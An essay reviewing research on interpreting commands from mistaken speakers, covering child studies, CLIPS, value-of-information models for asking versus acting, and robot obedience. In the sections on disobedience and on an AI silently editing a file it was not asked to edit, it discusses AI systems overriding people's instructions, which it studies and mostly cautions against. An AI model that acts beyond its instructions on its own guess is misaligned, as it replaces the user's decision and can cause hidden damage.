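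The same arithmetic weakens the three-box result. Suppose a child is 90% sure that the adult wants her toy back. If the adult does want it, she still has a 10% chance of trying the third box, because people forget where they put things. If she wants a box open for some other reason, she is equally likely to try any of the three. When she tries the third box, the probability that she wants the toy is $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.033)$, or about 0.73. A child who takes full account of the adult's belief could therefore still fetch the toy.

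Priewasser and colleagues have shown that children can behave this way without using the belief, but not that they ignore it. If she instead tries the box where she left the toy, which she has a 90% chance of doing when she wants it, the probability rises to 0.96. A child who uses her belief should therefore fetch the toy somewhat more often in that case, while a child who doesn't should fetch it equally often in both. Detecting this difference would take far more children than either study tested.

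### Systems that look past the literal instruction

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Greg Trafton and colleagues described a robot that works out what a person can see from where they are standing. If someone tells it to go to "the cone" and an obstacle hides one of two cones from that person, the robot goes to the one the person can see. As in the director task, the listener, here a robot, uses the speaker's limited view to find the referent. To help the carpenter, the robot would also need a record of what she saw before she left and some idea of what she wants.

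Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system that does infer goals. It is called CLIPS, and one of its test worlds is a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. A person wants one of the gems and may ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. CLIPS works in three stages:

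1. For each gem, it plans how the person and the assistant could reach it together.
2. It checks how well each plan fits what the person has done and said. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind.
3. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the gems that are still plausible.

A literal listener might pick up any red key, while CLIPS picks one that opens a door on the way to a gem the person seems to want. In a simulated household, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to work out how many of each are needed.

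If CLIPS treated its own actions as part of the person's plan, it could infer from its own inactivity that the person wanted something that required no help, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it learn only from the person's actions and words. They report that it inferred goals and helped much better than GPT-4V, a language model that could also read images, and better than systems that used only the words or only the actions. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters. GPT-4V is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

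In simplified form, the inference from the person's words $u$ and actions $a^h$ is

$$P(g \mid u, a^h) \propto P(g)\, P(u \mid s, \pi_g)\, P(a^h \mid s, \pi_g)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the joint plan for goal $g$ and $s$ is the actual state of the world. The model contains no separate term for what the person believes. It represents neither false beliefs nor limited views, because it assumes that the person plans from the world as it is. If someone moved a key while the person wasn't looking, CLIPS would interpret the request as though the person knew, like the helper in the last column of the carpenter's table.

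In principle, the simple remedy is for the system to use the person's believed state in place of $s$ when it interprets their words and actions, and the real state when it chooses its own. It would have to track what the person has seen and, where it was unsure, consider several possible beliefs for each goal. That multiplies the number of plans to compute. With three possible beliefs and four gems, it would need 12 sets of plans instead of four.

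### Speakers who want exactly what they asked for

Even after inferring a speaker's goal, a listener should sometimes follow the words as spoken. The man who watched the caterpillar move and then tugged at the empty box apparently wanted that box open, and most 18-month-olds helped him open it. If the carpenter had watched her colleague swap the tools, "the red toolbox" would mean that she wants the sander or the box itself, and a listener too eager to correct her would mistakenly bring the drill.

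Even a speaker with a false belief may want the literal act. The carpenter in the example wants the red box for its own sake with probability 0.28, in which case her mistake about the drill is irrelevant. As with the milk in the cupboard, hearing the command again wouldn't settle which object she wants. Knowing what she was just doing would help more. A half-drilled row of holes suggests that she wants the drill, and an open van door that she wants the box.

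The answer also depends on which goals the listener considers. CLIPS chooses from a fixed list, with four gems in one world and six to 12 household tasks in the other. People often want one thing for the sake of another. The carpenter wants the box to get the drill, the drill to make a hole, and the hole to hang a shelf. If the drill is broken, the helper can borrow another one and still serve her purpose. But if he decides she really wants a shelf on the wall and glues it up himself, he has gone too far, because she may have had reasons for wanting screws that he doesn't know about.

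The same question arises when no object has moved but the speaker's plan won't work. Suppose someone says "Open the window to cool the room" when the air outside is hotter. She has stated her goal, so the listener can draw the blinds or turn on a fan instead. But if she says only "Open the window", she may want fresh air, and then opening it is right however hot it is outside.

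## Choosing between acting, correcting and asking

A listener can understand a command, know that it rests on a mistake and still be unsure what to do. Suppose a woman asks her assistant for the blue folder. When she last looked, it held a report and some invoices. A colleague has since moved the report to a green folder, which the assistant knows and she doesn't. She may want the report, or she may want the invoices, which are still in the blue folder. The assistant can respond in four ways:

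- Do what she literally said, and bring the blue folder.
- Act on the goal he infers, and bring the green folder without comment.
- Act and tell her, by bringing the green folder and mentioning that the report is in it now.
- Correct her or ask before acting: "The report's in the green folder now. Is that what you want?"

He could also bring both folders, which would often be simplest, but assume that he has to choose one.

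### How sure the listener has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that she wants the report, as he judges it from her words and what he knows of her plans. The right folder is worth 10. The wrong one is worth −5, because she puts it in her bag and discovers the mistake at a meeting. Asking costs 2 and then gets her the right folder. Leaving aside acting and telling for now, the expected values are

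$$\text{Bring green} = 10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$$

$$\text{Bring blue} = 10(1-p) - 5p = 10 - 15p$$

$$\text{Ask} = 10 - 2 = 8$$

He should bring the green folder when $p$ is above 13/15 (about 0.87), bring the blue one when $p$ is below 2/15 (about 0.13), and ask in between. At $p = 0.7$, for example, the green folder is the better guess, but bringing it has an expected value of only 5.5, less than asking. The wrong folder is 15 points worse than the right one, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is more than 2 in 15.

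Suppose that a client is sitting in her office and the report is about him. If she only wanted the invoices, carrying the report in would do serious harm, so wrongly bringing the green folder has a value of $-100$. Bringing it without asking is then better than asking only if $110p - 100$ is more than 8, which puts the upper threshold at about 0.98. The lower threshold doesn't change, because bringing the blue folder is no riskier than before.

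Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used the same reasoning for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated from an open message how likely the user was to want the calendar. It did nothing if the estimate was below a lower threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on the circumstances. The threshold for opening the calendar should be higher when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar is then more of a nuisance. It can be lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help.

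Many later AI systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that this ignores the stakes. If an assistant acts whenever he is 90% sure, acting has an expected value of 8.5 in the ordinary case, against 8 for asking. With the client in the room, the expected value of acting falls to −1, while asking is still worth 8.

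Dong and colleagues' system compares the expected benefit of asking a question with the burden on the user. They tested it on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The system did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### Questions that can change the decision

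In their notation, the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action given the listener's present beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ is his beliefs after the answer $y$. The listener should ask if the question is worth more than its cost. At $p = 0.7$, the best action without asking is worth 5.5 and the right folder is worth 10, so the question is worth 4.5, well above its cost of 2.

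The simple model assumes that he asks a good question. If he asks, "Do you want the blue folder?", she will say yes whether she wants the report or the invoices, because she thinks both are in it. Her answer doesn't change $p$, so the question is useless. Her false belief shapes her answer as well as her command, so a useful question has to include the fact she lacks. Correcting and asking are therefore one response here. If he tells her that the report has moved, she can work out which folder she wants.

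A question can also reduce the listener's uncertainty without helping him decide what to do. Asking the speaker which meeting she is going to might settle several things he was wondering about, but it is no use if she would need the same folder at either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to systems that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. In the paper's tests on ambiguous questions, two such systems gave answers about as good as those of its own system, REVOIR, but with one of the language models used, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

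*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns the same idea into a test. An AI system must make a plan, and a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. Because each plan is the solution to an optimization problem, a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. People therefore don't have to judge whether a question was worth asking.

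### Acting first and telling her afterwards

If the assistant brings the green folder and says that the report is in it, she finds out at once if he has guessed wrong. Suppose that telling her costs 0.5 and a second trip costs 5. A wrong guess then leaves her with 4.5 instead of −5, and a right one with 9.5. The expected value of acting and telling is therefore $4.5 + 5p$:

| Response | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.98$ |
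|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring blue, say nothing | 8.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −4.7 |
| Bring green, say nothing | −3.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Bring green and tell her | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Ask first | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Acting and telling is best when $p$ is between 0.7 and 0.95. Bringing the blue folder and mentioning that the report has moved is best when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.3. Asking is best only when he is quite unsure, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. With the client in the room, however, telling her afterwards would not undo the harm, so he would again have to be about 98% sure.

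Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR to estimate the value of asking first and the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction, then take the better option. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking first added nothing. In tests with one small language model, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when users could correct it. Giving reasoning models more time to think didn't have this effect. It generally made them ask less, whether or not asking would have helped.

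REVOIR also did well in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences, much the same as a system that always asked, but it asked only about one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%.

Language models simulated the users in both tests. The simulated user in the first test could detect answers that didn't match its goal, but a speaker with a false belief may be unable to. If the assistant silently brings the blue folder, the woman puts it in her bag thinking the report is inside, and she has no reason to correct him. Relying on corrections is therefore much safer when the listener also says what he knows.

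### What the simple model leaves out

The next table shows how several complications change the choice between asking and the two silent responses. He should ask when $p$ lies between the two values:

| Change to the example | Bring blue if $p$ is below | Bring green if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| He is only 90% sure that the report has moved | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| She gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 0.23 | 0.77 |
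| Asking costs 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Leaving her belief uncorrected costs 3 later | never | never |

The listener may be the one who is mistaken. Perhaps she put the report back in the blue folder this morning, and her asking for that folder is some evidence that she did. The green folder is right only if she wants the report and the report is there. If the chance that it is there is $r$, then $pr$ replaces $p$ in the formulas. Once $r$ falls below 0.87, he should never bring the green folder unasked, however sure he is that she wants the report. In this case, he can look inside the folder, which is easier than asking her.

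She may also answer wrongly, perhaps because she is only half listening. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that remember what their users prefer, includes a mathematical model in which asking carries a fixed penalty and the answer is sometimes wrong. A listener who always follows the answer should ask only if his chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer. In the folder example, that is 2/15 + 0.1, or about 0.23. He can do better by weighing her answer against what he already knew. This result comes from the mathematics and isn't evidence of how reliable people's answers are.

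Interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. If she is on the phone, the penalty for asking might be 6, and he should then guess unless he is very unsure. If the penalty is more than 7.5, he should never ask, because even a coin toss between the folders has an expected value of 2.5. He might do better to wait until she hangs up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, who showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues on the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions. Horvitz designed LookOut to wait longer before offering help when an email was longer, because people took more time to read it.

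Needless questions can also make users' answers to necessary ones less useful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

Finally, an uncorrected belief can cause mistakes later. If he brings the green folder, she might realise that something has changed, but if he hands over only the report, she will go on thinking it is kept in the blue one. Next week she may post the blue folder to someone who needs the report. If there is a 20% chance of a mistake with a penalty of 15, his silence carries an average penalty of 3. That is more than the penalty for asking, so neither silent response can be best, even if he is certain which folder she wants. Bringing the green folder and telling her can still be best, because telling her adds a penalty of only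 0.5.

### The speaker's claim to decide

So far the assistant has treated the choice as a calculation about what she wants. She might object that it is her folder and her meeting, so he should do as she says. This objection is stronger about what to take to the meeting, which is up to her, than about where the report is, since she has no special authority over that and he knows better.

Two AI companies have written down how they want their models to handle this. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the user may have made a mistake, the model should lean towards checking before it does anything that could have serious consequences. It must stay within the limits it has agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest, but it can say that a wider scope would help and ask for approval.

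Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the equivalent document for its Claude models, says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". A model that is fixing one bug should point out others it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. Anthropic limits this to decisions within the user's "own life and purview". Both documents state what the companies want, which isn't evidence of what their models do.

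A false belief complicates the woman's right to decide, because she chose the blue folder thinking the report was in it and never chose to leave the report behind. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, includes one on correcting misinformation, because a misinformed user may act against her own goals. Correcting her can therefore support her agency even though it means pushing back. Telling the woman that the report isn't in the blue folder lets her decide what to do, whereas silently bringing that folder follows her words without respecting any decision she made about the actual situation, and silently bringing the green one replaces her decision with the assistant's guess.

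Telling her also makes her next request better evidence of what she wants. When the mother in the earlier example repeated that the milk should go in the cupboard, her son still couldn't tell whether she had a false belief or an unusual goal. If he had first told her the milk was fresh, and she had believed him, repeating the command would have ruled out the false belief. Likewise, if the assistant says that the report has moved and the woman still asks for the blue folder, he should bring it, even if he thinks she will regret it.

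One way to account for her authority in the example is to subtract a penalty for overriding her words. If the penalty is more than 2, bringing the green folder without asking can never beat asking. Another way is to treat her words as a rule that he may not break without permission, as OpenAI does with an agreed scope. The two approaches can lead to different choices when he can't reach her. Suppose that she needs the folder in five minutes, he is 90% sure that she wants the report, and the penalty is 3. With the penalty, he should bring the green folder, which has an expected value of 5.5, against −3.5 for the blue one. Under the rule, he has to bring the blue folder and probably leaves her without the report. The rule seems too strict for an assistant who knows her well, but it makes more sense for one whose estimates of $p$ nobody has checked.

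### When a robot does better by disobeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot can serve a person better by disobeying her. In their model, the person repeatedly orders the robot to take one of several actions. She knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, but the robot has to learn this from her orders. She usually orders a good action but sometimes makes random errors, much as the speaker in the rational speech act model does when choosing words. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

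Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra value it can expect to provide compared with simply obeying, where $R$ is how good an action is for her:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model, acting on the best estimate of what a person wants, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Unless the person always gives the best order, the robot will sometimes do better by disobeying. For example, if a robot has seen someone order vegetarian lunches for a month, it can recognise an order for beef as a slip. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it takes longer to learn what she wants.

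The gain can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose its model includes the price of lunch and whether it contains meat, but not who will eat it. When the person orders beef for a guest, the robot takes this for a mistake and brings lentils. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

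The same thing can happen with the folders. The advantage of silently bringing green instead of blue is $30p - 15$. If the assistant thinks $p$ is 0.9, he expects to gain 12, but if $p$ is really 0.3, he will lose 6 on average.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best. If it often finds none, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

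The person in their model makes random errors, which average out over many orders, but errors from a false belief don't. A woman who thinks the report is in the blue folder will ask for the blue folder every time she wants the report, and the robot will grow more certain that she likes blue folders. To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what she believes.

Also, their robot can only obey or disobey. It can't ask her or tell her anything, disobeying carries no penalty in itself, and in the simplified version they analyze, one action doesn't affect what happens next. The proof therefore leaves out the considerations that favoured asking and telling in the folder example. It shows that disobedience can beat obedience, but not that it beats asking a short question.

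### Arguments for a single policy

Some people might prefer a listener who always responds in the same way, so that they know what to expect.

A listener who acts silently on the speaker's goal gives her what she wants without taking up her attention. The apprentice who heard "the little hole" and fitted both holes of a pump part over the teeth did this, and no one needed an explanation. As early as 1970, programs called "Do What I Mean" were correcting programmers' errors automatically. Silence can make sense even when the listener doesn't act. In *MindHelper* (2026), a man has a false belief about where an apple is. A robot says nothing about it until he fails to find the apple, then fetches it from the refrigerator.

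When a listener silently acts on a guess about what the speaker meant, the speaker may not notice a mistake. The woman can correct a wrong guess if she sees that the folder is green. But if she asks an AI system to edit one file and it edits another without telling her, because it thinks she meant that one, she may not find out until the change has caused damage.

The argument for always correcting is that the listener can't tell how much harm a false belief will do. The assistant knows that the report has moved, but not what else the woman plans to do on the assumption that it hasn't, so only she can judge how much her mistake matters. An obvious objection is that everyone has many false beliefs that never matter. A listener who corrected all of them would be exhausting, and the speaker would soon stop paying attention.

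A listener can filter corrections by relevance. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot lists the objects whose location a person seems to have wrong, and a language model picks those relevant to the person's task. But someone who thinks listeners can't foresee what will matter has no reason to trust this filter. A narrower policy is to correct only the belief the command depends on. This avoids most of the difficulty, because the speaker has just acted on that belief and the listener doesn't have to guess whether it matters.

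Literal compliance is appealing because the speaker knows what she will get. If the result is wrong, she can look for the mistake in her own words instead of wondering what the listener was thinking. It also prevents the harm a listener could do by acting on a poor idea of what she wants. Milli and colleagues found that a robot acting on a poor model of a person's wants can do worse than one that simply obeys.

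But the speaker can predict the result only if she knows the situation, and a speaker with a false belief doesn't. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users are mistaken, describes a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the programmer is working in the wrong software environment, which the assistant couldn't tell from the programmer's words alone. Reinstalling the package does what was asked, but the error remains.

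A listener who complies and also says what he knows avoids most of this objection, as long as the literal act does no lasting harm. But if the woman tells her assistant to shred the blue folder, not knowing that a colleague has put the only signed copy of a contract in it, he has to tell her about the contract before shredding anything.

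## How people and machines correct a mistaken speaker

A listener who decides to correct a speaker must also choose what to tell her. "You're wrong about the folder" is true, but it doesn't tell her where the report is. Two papers from the 1980s on question-answering systems describe what a helpful correction should contain, and most of their proposals also apply to commands.

### True answers that mislead

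*Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) gives the example of a student who asks an adviser, near the end of term, whether he can drop a course. The deadline has passed, so the correct answer is no. But he is asking because he is doing badly, and he expects an adviser to mention any other option. If she says only "no", he will conclude that there isn't one, so she adds that he can take an incomplete, which would give him more time to finish the work.

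Grice held that speakers shouldn't say what they believe to be false. Joshi and colleagues go further. If an answer might lead someone to infer something false, the person answering should add whatever prevents it. The adviser plans her direct answer, works out what the student would conclude from it, checks that against what she knows, and then adds to the answer if necessary. What she adds depends on the facts:

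| What the adviser knows | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Dropping the course would help, and nothing else would | Yes, and it's the only way |
| Dropping it would help, but something else is better | Yes, but there is a better way |
| Dropping it won't help, but something else would | No, but you can do this instead |
| Nothing would help | No, and there is no other way |

An act can mislead in the same way, as when the assistant silently brings the blue folder. People tend to assume that nothing is unusual unless they hear otherwise. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. Most associate professors have tenure, so a plain "yes" would suggest that Sam does too. If he doesn't, the helpful answer is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

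An answer that works now can fail later. Suppose a new user of a mail program has read all his messages and asks how to leave the program. He can press the return key, but only when he has finished reading; at other times he has to type "QUIT". If an expert mentions only the return key, the user may be stuck next time. Likewise, an assistant who brings the report in the green folder should say whether the report is there permanently or just for today.

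Because nobody can prevent every false conclusion, Joshi and colleagues require the person answering to check only the facts she already has in mind when working out her answer. This keeps the task manageable, but the limit stays the same however much harm a false conclusion would do. For example, an assistant can shred a folder without thinking about its contents, so the rule might not require him to mention the signed contract inside. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to define more precisely which facts count as being in mind.

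### Finding the mistake in a plan

In an example from *A Model of Plan Inference* (Pollack, 1986), a man wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The plan won't work because Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to him. The paper shows that the best correction depends on what the man is wrong about.

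Pollack treats a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. The man intends to set the permissions, believes that he can, and believes that this will keep Tom out. He has a plan even if those beliefs are false, just as someone can plan to phone Kathy at the hospital without knowing that she has gone home. The listener has her own beliefs about what the permissions do. She thinks they keep a person $z$ out on two conditions:

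$$\text{faculty-only permissions keep out } z \quad \text{if} \quad \neg\,\text{faculty}(z) \wedge \neg\,\text{manager}(z)$$

To correct him, she looks for a belief that would explain why he expects the plan to work. He may know both conditions and wrongly think Tom meets them, or he may not know about the second condition.

| What the man doesn't know | What to tell him |
|---|---|
| Tom is the system manager | Tom is the system manager |
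| Permissions don't apply to the system manager | Permissions don't apply to the system manager |
| Both of these facts | Both facts |
| Nobody can set permissions in that way | He can't do it, but a password-protected subdirectory would keep Tom out |

Telling a speaker what Tom's job is won't help if he already knows it. The right correction also depends on what the speaker knows when she says "Open the window to cool the room". If she doesn't know how hot it is outside, the listener should tell her. If she knows but thinks an open window always cools a room, the listener has to explain why this one won't.

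Sometimes no belief would explain the plan. If both people know that Tom is on the faculty, the listener can't see why the man would expect faculty-only permissions to keep Tom out. Pollack calls such a request incoherent. The listener hasn't identified a mistake to correct, so she has to ask the man what he means.

Earlier systems used one set of beliefs for both the person asking and the system answering, so they couldn't represent most of these mistakes. Konolige and Pollack's later paper, *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, presents a way to compare the reasons for attributing different plans to someone without assuming that the plans are correct. Nearly forty years after those earlier systems, CLIPS still assumed that people base their plans on the world as it actually is.

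Pollack's program, SPIRIT, handled only a few questions about computer mail. It had no way to select the relevant facts, so it always gave the fullest answer it could, and it treated its information as complete and correct. Neither paper from the 1980s tested whether people did better after receiving such corrections.

### Infants who warn an adult

People seem to start correcting others before they can talk. In Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, 84 infants aged 12 or 18 months could warn an adult about an unpleasant object hidden in her way. They pointed at the object more often than when it was pleasant or when the adult had seen someone put it there.

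An infant could do this by noticing only that the adult doesn't know about the object. *18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance* (Knudsen and Liszkowski, 2012) tested whether infants also consider what the adult wrongly believes. An adult showed disgust at something like a crumpled tissue, then played with a toy at two boxes, left it in one and went out. While she was away, a second woman removed the toy and put a disgusting object in each box. The adult then walked back along a path that didn't show which box she would choose.

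In a third experiment, the adult gave the toy to the second woman before leaving, so she didn't know which box it would be in. Each experiment had 19 infants and up to four trials per infant. "First box" in the table means the box that held the toy first:

| What the adult believed | Points per trial at the first box | Points per trial at the other box | Infants who pointed more at the first box | Infants who pointed more at the other box |
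|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy was in the first box | 0.71 | 0.41 | 12 | 1 |
| The same, after she had treated both boxes alike | 0.38 | 0.18 | 9 | 2 |
| She didn't know which box it was in | 0.44 | 0.46 | 4 | 6 |

When the adult had a false belief, infants mostly warned her about the box she was likely to choose. They could have done this by assuming that people return to where they left something. Assuming only that ignorant people get things wrong wouldn't have been enough, because both boxes were wrong.

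The groups were small, and the preference wasn't reliable on the first trial alone, when 7 of 11 and then 5 of 8 first points were at the expected box. The researchers compared the boxes within each experiment but didn't report a direct test of the difference between false belief and ignorance. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating some findings on how infants respond to requests and help adults, so this one needs repeating too.

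It is also unclear what the infants were telling her. Pointing at the box could mean "there's something nasty in there" or "your toy isn't there any more". The researchers favour the first reading, a warning that would have helped her avoid the tissue but not told her that her toy was gone.

### Children who answer with the truth

Young children usually fail the false-belief task by saying where the object really is. Hansen (2010), in *If you know something, say something*, suggests that they may be trying to help. A firefighter might ask an office worker where the manager thinks the fire is. If the manager thinks it is in the kitchen but the worker knows it is in the basement, "In the kitchen" would be a correct answer, but it would send the firefighter to the wrong place. A child who hears "Where does Jill think the chocolate is?" may likewise think that the adult wants to find the chocolate.

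Hansen tested 73 preschoolers in Sydney, whose average age was just under four. Some heard the usual question, and others heard one that began with what they and the experimenter both knew, such as "You and I know that the ball is in the red cup." The child then had no need to tell the experimenter where the ball was. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | Usual wording | "You and I know" |
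|---|---|---|
| Where someone thinks the ball is | 22 | 59 |
| What someone thinks is in a box | 4 | 63 |
| What the child had thought was in the box | 20 | 70 |

The new wording clearly helped, but perhaps partly because it named the wrong answer. The two box tasks each had only two plausible answers, so a child who avoided the one just named would always be right. When the ball could be in any of three cups, the same child would be right half the time, not far below the 59% that Hansen found.

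Hansen checked for this strategy with questions where the object named was also the right answer, and children got at least 83% right. But those questions were about what the child and the experimenter knew, which is easier to answer than what someone else thinks. A wish to inform probably explains some of the errors on the usual task, though how many is unclear. Children who heard the new wording still answered wrongly more than a third of the time.

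### Correcting a belief and overriding a request

A listener can also make up for a speaker's mistake without pointing it out. In Martin and Olson (2013), *When kids know better*, three-year-olds often gave an adult a better object than the one requested. Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better* reports that 58 children first examined pairs of objects, such as a real phone and a toy one, or a working marker and a dried-up one. An experimenter then said they wanted to make a call, write a note, put the note on a wall or pour water, and asked for a particular object. Yale Daily News reported that when the requested object didn't work, children handed over the working one more than two thirds of the time.

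BPS Research Digest (2013) describes a further test in which the experimenter wanted a broken object for an unusual job it could still do. A cup with a hole in it, for example, is no use for water but could still cut circles out of dough. The children readily handed the object over, so they were evidently judging it by what the adult wanted to do with it, not simply avoiding broken objects.

A child who hands an adult a working cup instead of the broken one she asked for overrides her request without correcting her belief. If he tells her that the cup she asked for is broken, he corrects her belief but leaves the choice to her. Three-year-olds can do this too. ScienceBlog's *3-year-olds will override adults' instructions if they 'know better'* reports that they tried to warn adults who reached for an empty crayon box to draw, or who put on a wet sweatshirt because they were cold.

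Overriding the request was easy to justify in the phone example because the adult had said she needed to make a call, and a toy phone can't make one. It is harder to justify when someone wants the object for its own sake. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* tested 100 five-year-olds and found that children who were asked for chocolate gave fruit snacks instead if the chocolate would make the person sick. They didn't override the request when the only alternative was carrots, perhaps because carrots were too far from what the person wanted. Even without a good substitute, a child can still correct the person by saying that the chocolate will make them sick.

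### Robots that keep track of beliefs

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) built a robot that reasons about a person's beliefs as well as the facts, described in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*. Its program uses KD45, a logic in which a person's beliefs must be consistent but can be false. One method updates these beliefs as things happen. Another resolves discrepancies by giving a modified goal to an ordinary planning program, which looks for actions that would achieve it, so the robot can plan to change what someone believes the same way it plans to move a cup.

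The robot also has to decide which false beliefs are worth mentioning. In *GOMA* (2024), a robot aims to speak only when necessary. If the robot and the person have the same goal and the same beliefs about their surroundings, they will make the same joint plan and the robot has nothing to add. It has a reason to speak when a difference in their goals or beliefs affects that plan. If a woman thinks the milk is in the fridge but it is on the table, the robot can keep quiet until she is going to need milk.

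Sometimes the robot causes the false belief by moving something while the person is out of the room. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) model people's mental states, partly to reduce such misunderstandings and make the robot's behaviour easier to understand.

All these systems depend on an accurate record of what the person has seen and heard. If a colleague has already told the woman about the milk without the robot noticing, the robot will correct a belief she no longer has.

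### The broken window handle

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a language model playing a listener would respond sensibly to a mistaken request. In one scene, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, but sometimes one or both characters don't know that. The model receives the listener's memories and chooses the listener's next action from four options.

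The researchers ran 200 simulations, 40 for each of five versions. The other scenes used different indirect remarks, such as veiled threats and sarcasm. For the window scene, the versions were:

| Version | Speaker knows about the handle | Listener knows about the handle | Listener knows what the speaker knows | What the listener should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Say that the window can't be opened |
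| 2 | Yes | No | No | Try to open it |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Say whether it will open despite the handle |

In the last version, the listener knows that the speaker knows about the handle, so the speaker must be asking whether the window will open anyway rather than making an ordinary request.

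The model often chose the wrong action in all five versions, with no clear pattern among them. It did no better when the prompt stated what one character knew about the other's knowledge. The model also narrated the effects of each action and later rated how well those effects fitted the scene. Its average ratings never exceeded 2.11 out of 5.

Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model doesn't reason about beliefs. But in versions 1, 3 and 4, the listener could choose the right action by knowing that the handle was broken, without considering what the speaker knew. Errors in these versions may mean that the model failed to use even the listener's own knowledge, or that something about the simulation confused it. Comparing versions 3 and 5 is a better test of whether the model used the speaker's belief, because they differ only in that belief.

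The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini in November 2024, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. Most of the newer GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested on the director task made the right choice once the prompt stated what the director didn't know.

The actions in the simulation also leave out much of what makes a correction useful. If the listener only says "no", the speaker may think he is busy or unwilling. If he says "The handle's broken", he corrects the belief her request depends on. If he knows she is too hot, he can add that the fan works.

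### Before, during or after the act

*Infants' appreciation of others' mental states in prelinguistic communication* (Knudsen, 2012) describes an experiment in which a woman searched four containers for an object, found it in the last one, put it back and left. A second woman then moved it to the container at the other end. When the first woman returned to continue, seven of sixteen 18-month-olds pointed to the object's new place before she reached for anything.

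Only one infant in 16 did so when the adult had seen the move. The number was the same when she had missed it but was cleaning the containers instead of searching for the object. The infants seem to have corrected a false belief only when it would affect what she was about to do, although the groups were again small.

Three more infants pointed after the adult had opened the empty container, bringing the total to 10 of 16. Among 24-month-olds, 11 of 16 pointed before she reached and 13 of 16 by the end. The totals could only rise with time, and by the end the adult had also given extra prompts by looking surprised and finally asking where the toy was. The increases therefore don't prove that infants find it easier to help after a mistake than to prevent one.

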